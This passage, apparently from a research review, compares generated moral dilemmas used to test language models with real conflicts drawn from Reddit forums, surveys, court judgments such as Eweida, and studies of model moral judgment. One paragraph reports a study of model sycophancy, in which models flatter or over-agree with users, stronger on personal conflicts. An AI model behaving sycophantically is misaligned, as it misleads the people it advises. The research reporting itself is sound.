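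Nguyen and colleagues also found that most posts fit a pair of topics, such as family and money, better than a single one. Many of the topics are not moral in themselves. A workplace fridge, for example, raises an ethical question only when colleagues fight over it. Generated sets usually put each dilemma under one heading, and a model asked for a "family" dilemma is not specifically prompted to include an unpaid loan.

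Length is another reason posts cover more ground than a three-sentence dilemma. Posts averaged between 371 and 433 words, depending on readers' verdict, and those in which readers blamed everyone were longest on average.

### Choices people have not made yet

Most people who post on "Am I the Asshole?" have already acted, whereas generated dilemmas are usually about what to do next, so advice forums are a closer match. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, collected more than 100,000 such choices, mainly from the forum r/Advice. GPT-3.5 picked out posts about a choice between two options, and GPT then described the options and wrote three reasons for and three reasons against each one. A second program scored these reasons on 207 attributes from earlier research on decisions, such as making money, being loyal or having friends.

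Many of the choices set money or work against relationships, including romance, friendship and closeness to family. Others set family closeness against personal growth, or stability against income. Few involved religion or physical health. The two startup dilemmas that Zhang and colleagues' models wrote fit the most common pattern well, so models can evidently reproduce a typical real trade-off, at least when the researcher pairs the right values.

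Bhatia and colleagues also asked a representative sample of Americans about choices they had faced. The attributes prominent on r/Advice were also prominent in the survey, with a correlation of 0.90. The same programs scored both collections, so any bias in their scoring would make the two look more alike. But the programs scored a careers forum as only weakly similar to the forums about friendship and personal advice, so they did distinguish between forums.

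This collection can't show how often people face exactly two options, because the researchers removed posts that didn't present exactly two. GPT also worded the costs and benefits. Human readers checked 100 of the dilemmas and judged about 96% of the options and 90% of the reasons accurate, so the summaries are mostly faithful. But like the posts in *Growth First, Care Second?*, they have taken on much of the form of a generated dilemma.

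### Asking people during the day

Forum users choose which conflicts to write about. Researchers can reduce this selection through experience sampling, in which they contact people at random moments and ask what has just happened. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used this method with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants received five signals a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for three days. Each time, they reported whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour.

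UIC Today's *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds* reports that participants brought up harm, fairness, authority and honesty. The researchers describe moral experiences as surprisingly frequent. Being the target of a moral or immoral act had the strongest effect on people's happiness, while committing one had the strongest effect on their sense of purpose.

An hour leaves people little time to forget an event or improve the story. The method also captures small events that nobody would bother to post. But it records moral acts, many of which involve no value conflict. For example, a man who sees a stranger return a dropped wallet can report it, but he has no decision to make. Three days would also rarely be long enough to capture a slow conflict, such as a disagreement about whether to have children. The study shows how researchers could sample real conflicts without relying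 on which stories volunteers choose to tell, but it doesn't show how common each subject is among those conflicts. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people whether they had been torn between two things they cared about.

### How subject mix changes a score

A difference in subject mix can change a model's test result even if every single dilemma is realistic. Suppose a test has *n* topics. Let *w*ₖ be the share of cases in topic *k*, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let *s*ₖ be the model's average score on that topic. The overall score is

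*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

In DailyDilemmas, each of the 17 topics has 80 of the 1,360 cases, so every *w*ₖ is about 5.9%. A hypothetical test built the same way includes family, the workplace and weddings among its 17 topics. If those three instead had the shares that Yudkin and colleagues found on the forum, the other 14 would split the remaining 66.4%. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

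| Topic | Equal shares | Forum-like shares | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5.9% | 21.0% | 60 | 85 |
| Workplace | 5.9% | 8.4% | 80 | 80 |
| Weddings | 5.9% | 4.2% | 70 | 80 |
| Each of the other 14 topics | 5.9% | 4.7% | 90 | 84 |
| **Overall score, equal shares** | | | **86.5** | **83.6** |
| **Overall score, forum-like shares** | | | **82.0** | **83.7** |

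When each type of conflict has an equal share, Model A beats Model B by almost three points. When the shares resemble those on the forum, Model A's score drops by 4.5 points and it falls behind, although both models' answers are the same. Nearly all of the drop comes from family conflicts, which Model A handles badly and which are now more than three times as common.

Model B's overall score barely changes with the mix of topics because its scores are similar across them. Researchers who use equal shares can avoid most of the problem by publishing the score for each topic, so that readers can apply their own shares. The same arithmetic applies when the score measures a preference, such as how often a model chooses truth over loyalty.

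Reweighting corrects the share of family cases but not their content, so a test made up of hidden affairs will still be a poor measure of how a model handles quarrels over chores. It also assumes that each case has one topic. If most real conflicts combine two, a model might do well on family cases and on money cases but badly when a brother hasn't repaid a loan. The 47 topics of Nguyen and colleagues form 1,081 possible pairs, so a test of 1,360 cases would average little more than one case per pair.

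### What forum accounts leave out

Forum posts give one side of a conflict. The wife who objected to Dungeons & Dragons, for example, might have described the marriage differently. In 89% of the posts that Yudkin and colleagues studied, the writer was also the person whose behavior was in question, and so had a reason to present it well. Wording seems to affect readers' judgments. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Zhou, Smith and Lee in which writers who described themselves in the passive voice were more likely to be found not at fault. Readers can ask for missing facts, and the forum has a verdict for "more information needed", but the same writer supplies them.

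Most writers also describe events afterward, when they know how things turned out and have had time to find reasons for what they did. They justify their decisions, and their posts may not show the uncertainty they felt when deciding. A minority write before acting and ask whether they would be in the wrong if they went ahead.

The forum's rules allow members to describe only non-violent conflicts, and Yudkin and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to ask about conduct that is plainly terrible. The posts are in English, and they warn that people in societies that put more weight on group harmony and duty to parents may have a different mix of dilemmas.

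Researchers narrow the selection further. Yudkin and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than five comments, and Nguyen and colleagues dropped those with fewer than ten, so both collections lack stories that didn't interest readers. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 135 posts and deliberately over-represents those that split voters. This was sensible for an experiment on disagreement, but anyone who reuses the posts as a sample of everyday life would conclude that people's conflicts are much more evenly balanced than they are.

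The experiment by Chen and colleagues also raises a doubt about the verdicts on Reddit. Participants judged a dilemma, saw how Reddit users had divided over it, and judged it again. In 15.9% of cases they changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% when they weren't shown other people's views. Reddit users can read earlier comments before adding their own, so the verdicts on a post are not independent.

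Finally, some of the stories may be invented. Yudkin and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Bhatia and colleagues all worked from text, so they could not confirm that the events took place. Writers who want attention have an incentive to exaggerate. Even in the paid survey, Yudkin and colleagues removed several nearly identical stories about a birthday party, which participants had produced with ChatGPT.

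### Posts written by AI

If language models now write many forum posts, comparing generated dilemmas with forum accounts is partly comparing model text with model text. This is mainly a problem for newer collections, because the posts that Yudkin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues studied all date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. None of the available estimates of how many posts models write is for "Am I the Asshole?" itself.

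*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, a sister forum to "Am I the Asshole?" with the same purpose. Its detector measures how closely a text follows the word choices a language model would make. The study counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability. By this standard the share was small overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some forums in some months. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. The main results concern comments, where "Am I the Asshole?" readers give their verdicts, so some "human" judgments in recent collections may also come from a model.

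Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied posts in 29 support forums, including r/relationship_advice. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points more in these forums than in hobby forums. Detectors misjudge individual texts, so they compared groups, which cancels out any error that affects both groups equally in both periods. AI-written posts may have become more common in the hobby forums too, so the total rise in the support forums may be larger. They found no clear rise in AI-written comments, but their detectors often missed comments by some of the models they tested.

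The highest recent estimate of AI-generated text on Reddit comes from Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector. Between April and June 2026 it classed 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The average "Am I the Asshole?" post would fall in the longer group. Pangram's sample may not match Reddit as a whole, because it consisted of posts that users of its browser extension came across and agreed to share (404 Media, *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). Gilbert (2026), a volunteer moderator, puts Reddit's overall share at around 5% in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* and gives moderators much of the credit. Collecting accounts from elsewhere online would probably not help, because Pew Research Center's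 *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's release.

At these levels the effect on a comparison is modest. Suppose human posts and generated dilemmas differ by *D* on some measure, such as how often the two sides are evenly matched, and a share *p* of the forum posts are AI-written and look just like generated dilemmas. The measured difference is then (1 − *p*)*D*. If *p* is 13%, the comparison would still show 87% of the true difference. Many AI-written posts would reduce the difference less than this, because a person may have asked a chatbot only to write up a real quarrel, which would change the style of the post but not its subject or stakes.

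Researchers can avoid the problem by using posts from before November 2022, but models are more likely to have memorized those posts and their verdicts.

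## What courts, mediators and employers record about disputes

An institutional record is what a court, mediator, employer or ethics committee wrote down about a dispute it handled. Unlike a forum account, it usually draws on both sides' accounts, and someone has often tested their claims. But institutions keep records for their own purposes, and they hear only the disputes that somebody brings to them.

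### What each kind of record keeps

Judges have to decide whether someone broke a rule, so they settle the facts that bear on the rule and leave out much of the rest. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes a made-up case used to train new mediators. A woman hits her husband's lover with a rock, and the lover complains to the police. The police and the court deal only with the attack. When the judge sends the two women to mediation, they start with the attack but soon move on to their fight over the man. A researcher who had only the court file would classify the dispute as an assault.

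Mediation can cover more of a conflict than a trial does, but it leaves less of a written record. Mediators usually promise confidentiality so that people can make offers and admissions without having them repeated in court. If the talks succeed, the record is a list of terms, such as who will pay, who will apologize, or which weekends the children spend with their father. The list contains no verdict and seldom explains what each side gave up. If the talks fail, there may be no record.

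People also change what they want during a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues report that victims of job discrimination often want only the job or promotion at first, but later become willing to accept money. Anyone who read only the settlement would think the dispute had been about money from the start.

Employers keep letters, meeting notes and the results of formal complaints. They write most of these records themselves, and the employee might describe the same events very differently. Starling's *Conflict at work* mentions research by Acas, the public body that helps people in Great Britain settle workplace disputes. In the disability discrimination claims it studied, employers said the conflicts were about absence or poor performance, while the employees felt they were about disability. A researcher who counted the subjects of disputes from employers' files would therefore get a different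 mix from one who asked the employees.

Separating couples who work things out themselves may leave no record. When a couple goes to court, the file contains what each partner asked for, their statements and the judge's order. Many countries keep such files private. The file can make a couple look further apart than they were. Felstiner and colleagues cite evidence from the 1960s that some divorce lawyers recommended going to court, which brought a large fee, instead of difficult and unprofitable reconciliation talks.

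### Four employees and their employers

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013) is an unusually full record of four conflicts between religious practice and an employer's rules. The court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In this case, four British Christians complained that the law had not protected their freedom of religion at work.

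| Applicant | What the employer required | Offers and proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia Eweida, airline check-in worker | Hide her cross under her uniform | The airline offered office work at the same pay, with no uniform. She declined. | Violation, by 5 votes to 2 |
| Shirley Chaplin, nurse | Remove her cross and chain | She proposed a chain with magnetic catches, and the hospital refused. It offered a brooch, or a high-necked top to cover the cross. She declined. | No violation, unanimous |
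| Lillian Ladele, registrar of births, deaths and marriages | Register same-sex civil partnerships | The council proposed that she do signings and paperwork but no ceremonies. | No violation, by 5 votes to 2 |
| Gary McFarlane, relationship counselor | Provide sex therapy to same-sex couples | He proposed that he could withdraw from some cases. His employer refused. | No violation, unanimous |

Each of these conflicts developed over time. Ms Eweida wore her cross under her clothes at British Airways until May 2006, when she decided to wear it openly. She gave way twice when managers objected. In September she refused, and the airline sent her home without pay. By the time it offered her the office job a month later, newspapers had begun to criticize the company. In November the airline announced a review of its rule, and in February 2007 she returned to her old job with the cross visible.

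The judges weighed each applicant's religious freedom against the employer's reason for the rule. They also allowed for a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the court gives national authorities in striking such balances. The judges accepted that British Airways had a legitimate aim in wanting to project a certain image, but thought the British courts had given it too much weight. The cross was discreet, the airline already allowed turbans and headscarves, and it had changed the rule within months.

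Ms Chaplin also wanted to wear a cross, but she worked on a ward for elderly patients. Her managers feared that a patient might pull the chain or that the cross might touch an open wound. The judges considered safety a much stronger reason than corporate image, and thought that hospital managers were better placed than an international court to assess the risk. In the other two cases, the employers' policies protected the right of same-sex couples to equal service, so the judges again gave the authorities wide discretion.

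Two judges dissented from the decision on Ms Eweida, relying on many of the same facts as the majority. The majority thought the airline's change of policy showed that the old rule had never been crucial. The dissenters replied that the rule could still have been worth keeping until the airline had looked into the matter. They also stressed that the airline had offered her office work without loss of pay, and that she came to work with the cross showing before it had answered her formal complaint.

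Mr McFarlane's case shows how a court can come to record a disputed fact as settled. He had counseled two lesbian couples at Relate, a relationship counseling service, and was training to give sex therapy. In January 2008 he told his manager that giving sex therapy to same-sex couples conflicted with his beliefs, but that he would do it if asked and would speak to his supervisor if problems arose. The manager took this as a promise to comply and dropped the investigation. The supervisor then said that Mr McFarlane was either confused or dishonest, and in March the manager dismissed him, concluding that he had made a promise he didn't intend to keep. In their reasons, the Strasbourg judges wrote of his "refusal to undertake to counsel homosexual couples". The fuller account is in the earlier pages of the judgment, but a summary of the ruling would probably omit it.

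The judges also had written comments to consider from twelve outside parties, including bishops, human rights groups and the National Secular Society. The society argued that an employee's freedom to resign is the ultimate protection for conscience. The judges instead treated the chance of finding another job as one factor among several.

### One applicant's case as a generated dilemma

In the three-sentence format of DailyDilemmas, Ms Ladele's case might read like this:

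> You are a marriage registrar, and your faith teaches that marriage is between a man and a woman. Your employer now requires every registrar to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. Do you conduct the ceremonies, or refuse and risk losing your job?

Nothing in this version is false, and the two values in conflict are clear. But it omits a good deal of what the judges, and the people involved, thought important:

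- Civil partnerships did not exist in Britain when she became a registrar in 2002, so she had not knowingly taken on this duty.
- The law did not oblige Islington, her local council, to give every registrar the new duty. Some other councils let registrars with religious objections opt out.
- At first she swapped shifts with colleagues. This continued until March 2006, when two of them complained that her refusal was discriminatory.
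- By May 2007 her refusal was causing problems with the rota, and gay colleagues had said that they felt victimized.
- After a disciplinary hearing, the council proposed that she handle signings and paperwork without conducting ceremonies.
- An employment tribunal decided in her favor in 2008, and a higher tribunal reversed the decision five months later.

A longer prompt could restore most of these facts, but someone would have to choose how to word them. The majority in Strasbourg recorded the colleagues' complaints in neutral terms. The two dissenting judges, who thought the council should have respected Ms Ladele's conscience, called the same complaints "back-stabbing by her colleagues". A model asked to use a single neutral narrator would hide this disagreement, which was part of why the case was hard.

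The question in the vignette, what Ms Ladele should do, also differs from the one the judges answered. The judges had to decide whether the British authorities, including the council and the courts, had stayed within their margin when they declined to make an exception for her. A person could think that she was right to follow her conscience and that the council was entitled to insist, or that both were wrong. The ruling therefore can't serve as the correct answer to the vignette, and a researcher who used it that way would be testing whether a model confuses a legal question with a personal one.

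The judgment in Ms Ladele's case also doesn't give everybody's view. Its account of the facts describes colleagues but no particular couple, although the dispute was about how couples should be treated. A generated dilemma might well include a couple waiting at the register office, and so show something the judgment leaves out.

### How few conflicts leave a formal record

Before a conflict reaches a court, someone has to take several steps. Felstiner and colleagues call the first "naming", which means recognizing an experience as harmful. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their trouble breathing as a problem. The second step is "blaming", which means holding somebody responsible, and the third is "claiming", which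 means asking that person or company for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side rejects the claim, whether openly or by stalling.

Most experiences that could become disputes drop out, especially at the early steps. People who blame themselves are less likely to complain, and many tell only their friends. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that use or cite this framework, found that these steps depend heavily on a person's institutional, political, cultural and legal surroundings, and on the people they talk to about the problem. Court records therefore overrepresent people who recognize a wrong, blame someone else and have the means and encouragement to pursue it.

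Acas' *How prevalent is individual conflict at work in Great Britain in 2025?* reports on a survey of 4,558 people of working age, conducted in August and September 2025. Among workers, 44% reported at least one conflict at work in the past year. Of these, 45% had discussed it with their manager, 30% had talked informally with the other person, and 19% had done nothing. Only 9% had made a formal grievance or complaint, 9% had left the organization, 2% had tried mediation with a trained mediator, and less than 0.5% had filed a claim with an employment tribunal. People could report more than one action.

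The four applicants in Strasbourg were therefore unusual in what their disputes were about, as well as in how far their cases went. The most common topic in the survey was capability and performance, meaning whether someone can do the job, which 38% of people with a conflict mentioned. Personal disagreements came next at 33%, followed by bullying, discrimination and harassment at 24%. Only 8% mentioned health and safety, the hospital's reason in Ms Chaplin's case.

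The survey doesn't measure how common value conflicts are at work, because Acas counted any disagreement, dispute or difficult relationship, including those with customers. An argument about whether a colleague is doing the job well, for example, may be mainly about facts. But a manager who has to give a poor review to a hardworking friend does face a value conflict, and such conflicts rarely go before a judge.

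Half of the people who reported a conflict said that it had been fully or largely resolved, while 31% said that it was mainly or completely unresolved. A judgment always ends in a decision and a generated dilemma stops just before one, so neither format leaves much room for the unresolved conflicts, in which people go on working together or try to.

### Why close cases may be more likely to reach trial

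Even among people who sue, those whose cases reach trial are not typical. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered an influential explanation, which Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), review along with later evidence. Suppose a plaintiff sues for a sum *J*. Let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *q* the defendant's estimate of the same chance. Let *K* be the amount that the two sides together would save by settling. Each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a trial, and the case goes to trial when

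*p* − *q* > *K*/*J*.

A dispute goes to trial only when the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement looks better to both of them than a trial.

Close cases produce these gaps more easily. In the model, each case sits on a line that represents the defendant's behavior, and the law sets a threshold on that line. Both sides know the threshold, but each estimates the case's position with some error. If the plaintiff believes the case lies on the threshold, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate of the position is one standard deviation (a typical error) more favorable to the defense puts the plaintiff's chance at only 16%. If the plaintiff instead believes the case lies two standard deviations on the defendant's side, the plaintiff estimates a chance of about 2%, and a defendant who again differs by one standard deviation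 estimates 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but their estimates of the plaintiff's chance differ by 34 percentage points in the first and about two in the second.

If a claim is for £100,000 and each side would save £10,000 by settling, *K*/*J* is 0.2. In the close case, the plaintiff expects £50,000 from a trial, less £10,000 in extra costs, and won't accept under £40,000. The defendant expects to lose £16,000 plus the same costs and won't pay more than £26,000, so they go to trial. In the weak case, the plaintiff expects about £2,000 from a trial and would spend £10,000 to get it, so almost any small payment will end the dispute.

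Priest and Klein's best-known prediction follows from this reasoning. If both sides have equal amounts at stake and get better and better at predicting outcomes, the cases that still reach trial will lie closer and closer to the threshold, and plaintiffs will win about half of them.

Klerman and Lee find strong support for the idea that tried cases differ from settled ones, but only modest support for the 50% prediction. In one study, medical experts reviewed the files of malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a real medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Klerman examined private criminal prosecutions from a period in thirteenth-century England when judges asked juries for verdicts even after the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. By contrast, Helland, Klerman and Lee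 found almost no selection in New York City cases, where settlements closely matched what plaintiffs could have expected at trial.

Evidence on the 50% prediction is harder to interpret. Joel Waldfogel found that win rates were close to 50% in types of case that seldom go to trial, as the model predicts, and far from 50% in types that often do. Siegelman and Waldfogel's *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999) tested the model's predictions about trial rates and win rates together, and found that the model fitted four of six types of case. Most studies find that plaintiffs don't win half of trials. This doesn't necessarily refute Priest and Klein, since one side often has more to lose. A doctor accused of malpractice, for example, risks their reputation as well as money.

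A win rate of 50% wouldn't prove that the individual cases were close. Plaintiffs would also win half the trials if half the cases were obviously strong and half were obviously weak. The basic model also assumes that both sides care only about money, which fits Ms Eweida poorly. She claimed £3,906.69 in lost earnings, damages for injured feelings, and about €37,000 in costs for the Strasbourg stage alone. The court awarded her €2,000 for distress, most of her costs and nothing for lost pay.

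Some kinds of dispute go to trial more often than others, which makes it very hard to infer from trials what ordinary disputes are like. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of all disputes are evenly matched, and that 20% of those go to trial, compared with 2% of lopsided ones. Evenly matched disputes will then make up about 53% of trials. They will also make up about 53% if 30% of disputes are evenly matched and the trial rates are 8% and 3%. A researcher with a perfect record of every trial couldn't tell these two situations apart without knowing how often each kind of dispute settles, and information about settled cases is scarce.

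Generated dilemmas tend to be balanced because researchers ask for balance, and litigated cases may be somewhat balanced because the clearer ones settle. Finding balance in both would therefore be poor evidence that ordinary conflicts are balanced. In some areas of law, trials may instead overrepresent one-sided cases, since the malpractice trials contained a disproportionate number of weak claims.

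### Language models on institutional and workplace cases

A few researchers have tested language models on material closer to these records. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, used 51 research-ethics cases from a university consortium's website, each with an expert's opinion. In one, a graduate student stays late in the lab and completes the last step in making a chemical compound. The next morning, a senior colleague repeats the test and takes credit for the result. When the student protests, the colleague laughs and says the step was obvious.

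The expert explains why science has no formula for dividing credit and, rather than giving a simple verdict, suggests that a group of experienced scientists examine how original the student's idea was. The expert also doubts that most students would take such a complaint beyond the colleague. Felstiner and colleagues described how people drop complaints early in this way, but a dilemma with two options would give a reader little reason to think of that outcome.

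Du and colleagues asked four models, all now several generations old, to analyze each case under five headings. They scored each answer by how closely its wording and meaning matched the expert's opinion, which language models had first summarized under the same headings. Average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.45, where an identical text would score 1. All four models did worst on proposed solutions, at 0.25 to 0.30. These scores measure resemblance more than quality. Telling the student to show the project head the previous night's lab notes might be good advice, but it could still score badly because the expert had proposed a committee. The researchers call the cases real but don't document whether the events happened or an ethicist made them up for teaching.

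In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, each wrote five replies to 20 real conflicts. Ten were workplace conflicts from the researchers' earlier studies, and ten were personal conflicts from r/rant, a Reddit forum where people vent. The models then rated the replies on a seven-point scale, with items such as whether the assistant was only telling the user what they wanted to hear.

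Models' replies to personal conflicts scored as more sycophantic than their replies to workplace ones. Models may be gentler about private life, but the difference could also come from how people told their stories. The personal conflicts came from r/rant, where people write to let off steam, while the workplace accounts came from research studies. With ten conflicts of each kind, the study can't separate the two explanations.

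Yu and Rau came close to comparing real and generated conflicts. In an earlier phase, about 1,000 people rated replies to conflicts that the researchers had written with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also wrote the replies, at five levels of agreement with the user, from critical to fawning. People could tell the levels apart, which supports the rating scale. But the ten models answered only the real conflicts, and people did not rate those answers. If the researchers gave the ten models both sets and had people rate all the replies, they could check whether each model's sycophancy in the invented conflicts predicts its sycophancy in the real ones.

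Other work studies how people argue and how models might help them settle. In KODIS, a collection of dispute dialogues that Hale and colleagues released in 2025, pairs of people from more than 75 countries played a buyer and a seller in a customer service dispute that the researchers had designed. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues tested models as mediators on 50 disputes that people had written for the study. Blind raters usually judged the models' messages at least as good as those that people wrote. Inventing the disputes avoided the confidentiality of real mediation, but it means neither project can show how a model would handle an argument that a couple has been having for ten years.

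None of these studies compares generated dilemmas with court judgments or mediation files. It would be easier to start with public judgments. Researchers could take a random sample of tribunal decisions, have a model write dilemmas on the same subjects, and ask readers to count the earlier offers, the people affected and the facts in dispute in each. To test how models answer, researchers would need recent decisions, because a model may have memorized one as old as *Eweida*.

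## What happens to model judgments when cases are messier

Generated dilemmas leave out much of what forum accounts and court files contain. These omissions matter for testing only if they change how models respond. Researchers have checked this by adding irrelevant detail to a case, offering more than two options, or retelling a real conflict from the other side. Most of the models they used are now at least a generation old, so the exact rates are out of date.

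### Noticing which facts matter

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) explains moral sensitivity with the example of someone who comes across an injured person in the street and sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. The paper argues that the writer of a ready-made vignette has already done this noticing by keeping the injury and leaving out the weekday.

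Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took part in two experiments. For each vignette, a model had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach a judgment, and name any further information it would need. People recruited online did the same. The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, including three from DailyDilemmas and three from Fränken and colleagues. The second used 12 vignettes from an unpublished collection of more naturalistic stories, which mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones. GPT-4o edited the stories to remove morally loaded words, and a moral philosopher chose the best.

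Almost 600 people in each experiment then compared the answers two at a time. From their choices, the researchers estimated a score *β* for each model relative to the lay people's answers. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*)),

so a score of 0 means the judges were equally likely to choose either.

On the published vignettes, four of the six models beat lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. On the naturalistic vignettes, no model did significantly better than lay people, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time, down from 53%. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as lay people did, so they were mainly weaker at identifying features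 and weighting them.

This is suggestive, but the two sets of vignettes differ in more than their irrelevant detail. They tell different stories, and the models may have seen the published ones in training. The researchers also scored the models relative to the best of several lay answers to each vignette, and different people wrote those answers in the two experiments. If the second group wrote better answers, every model's score would fall even if their own answers were just as good. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who didn't beat the lay people on any of the five tasks, so either expertise doesn't help with such cases or the judges couldn't recognize it.

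### Burying a clear case in noise

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It kept each vignette's moral content the same and added material that shouldn't matter. A model that picks out the right features in the clean version should list much the same ones in the noisy version. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which features are correct.

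GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them, spread almost evenly over 50 combinations of moral concerns and four social settings. They added three kinds of noise: a short emotional story before the vignette, irrelevant detail that GPT-5.4 worked into the vignette itself, and an unrelated chatbot conversation from WildChat before the vignette, as if the user had just changed the subject. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then listed the morally relevant features of each version.

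To compare the lists, the researchers turned their text into lists of numbers, or vectors. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each feature in one list they found the closest match in the other, then averaged these scores. Lists for unrelated vignettes had an average similarity of between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same vignette averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller model did far worse, with scores close to those for unrelated vignettes under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failures.

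The researchers acknowledge that stability doesn't prove sensitivity. A model that overlooks the same important fact in both versions will get a high score. Averaging can also hide a serious omission. If nine of ten features match with a similarity of 0.9 and the best match for the decisive one is 0.6, the average is still 0.87.

The two studies also tested different skills. For the follow-up's 1,000 vignettes, the researchers used a dictionary of moral words to reject cases with too little moral language, and they favored the clearest examples of each concern. In the earlier experiment, they had GPT-4o remove such language. The follow-up therefore shows that recent models can keep track of a clearly marked moral problem amid a lot of noise, but not that they would find an unmarked one, such as a quarrel over game nights described without words like "fairness".

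### An unpleasant story before the question

The emotional stories in the follow-up came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026). They took the idea from experiments on people, some of which suggest that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes people less so. They chose ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant short stories, about things like a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They also tried 30 pictures, which had similar but weaker effects.

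They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models on three collections. MoralChoice has short scenarios with two possible actions. Some scenarios are easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and others are true dilemmas. Norm Bank has one-line questions about whether some everyday action is wrong. The third collection was 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", which Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen used in a 2025 study of models' moral judgments.

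The largest effect was on the easy MoralChoice scenarios. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B was on average more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. Much of this drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because neutral and pleasant stories also made Llama do worse. Across the four models, the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was a little over 10 points.

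On the forum posts, unpleasant stories made models somewhat more likely to answer that everyone was in the wrong. The biggest increase was 7.1 points, for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on the forum posts or on Norm Bank.

Models may have been less distracted on real cases because those cases were much longer. The forum posts averaged 2,158 characters, the stories 941 and the Norm Bank questions 57. Models might have resisted distraction just as well on a generated case of 2,000 characters.

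Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. It seems to have been predicting what a person in that mood would do instead of answering what the user should do. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some more sensitive to the stories.

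These results are compatible with the more optimistic follow-up by Kilov and colleagues, which used the same 30 stories but tested much more capable models and asked them to list features. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models and measured their verdicts. A model could list the same considerations as before but weigh them differently and reach a different verdict.

### More than two options

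Choi and colleagues gave their 307 dilemmas to people and 15 models, first with the two original options and then with the compromise and the reframed option added. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows the percentage of choices each option received.

| Option chosen | Who wrote the added options | People | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
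| Compromise | People | 34.8% | 25.9% |
| Reframed option | People | 25.6% | 15.0% |
| Either of these | People | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Compromise | GPT-5 | 37.8% | 52.1% |
| Reframed option | GPT-5 | 24.5% | 29.9% |
| Either of these | GPT-5 | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Choosing at random among the four options would mean picking one of the added ones half the time. People picked them somewhat more often than that, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Models picked them less often than chance when people had written them, and far more often than chance when GPT-5 had. The models' overall preference for compromise therefore came entirely from the dilemmas with GPT-5's options.

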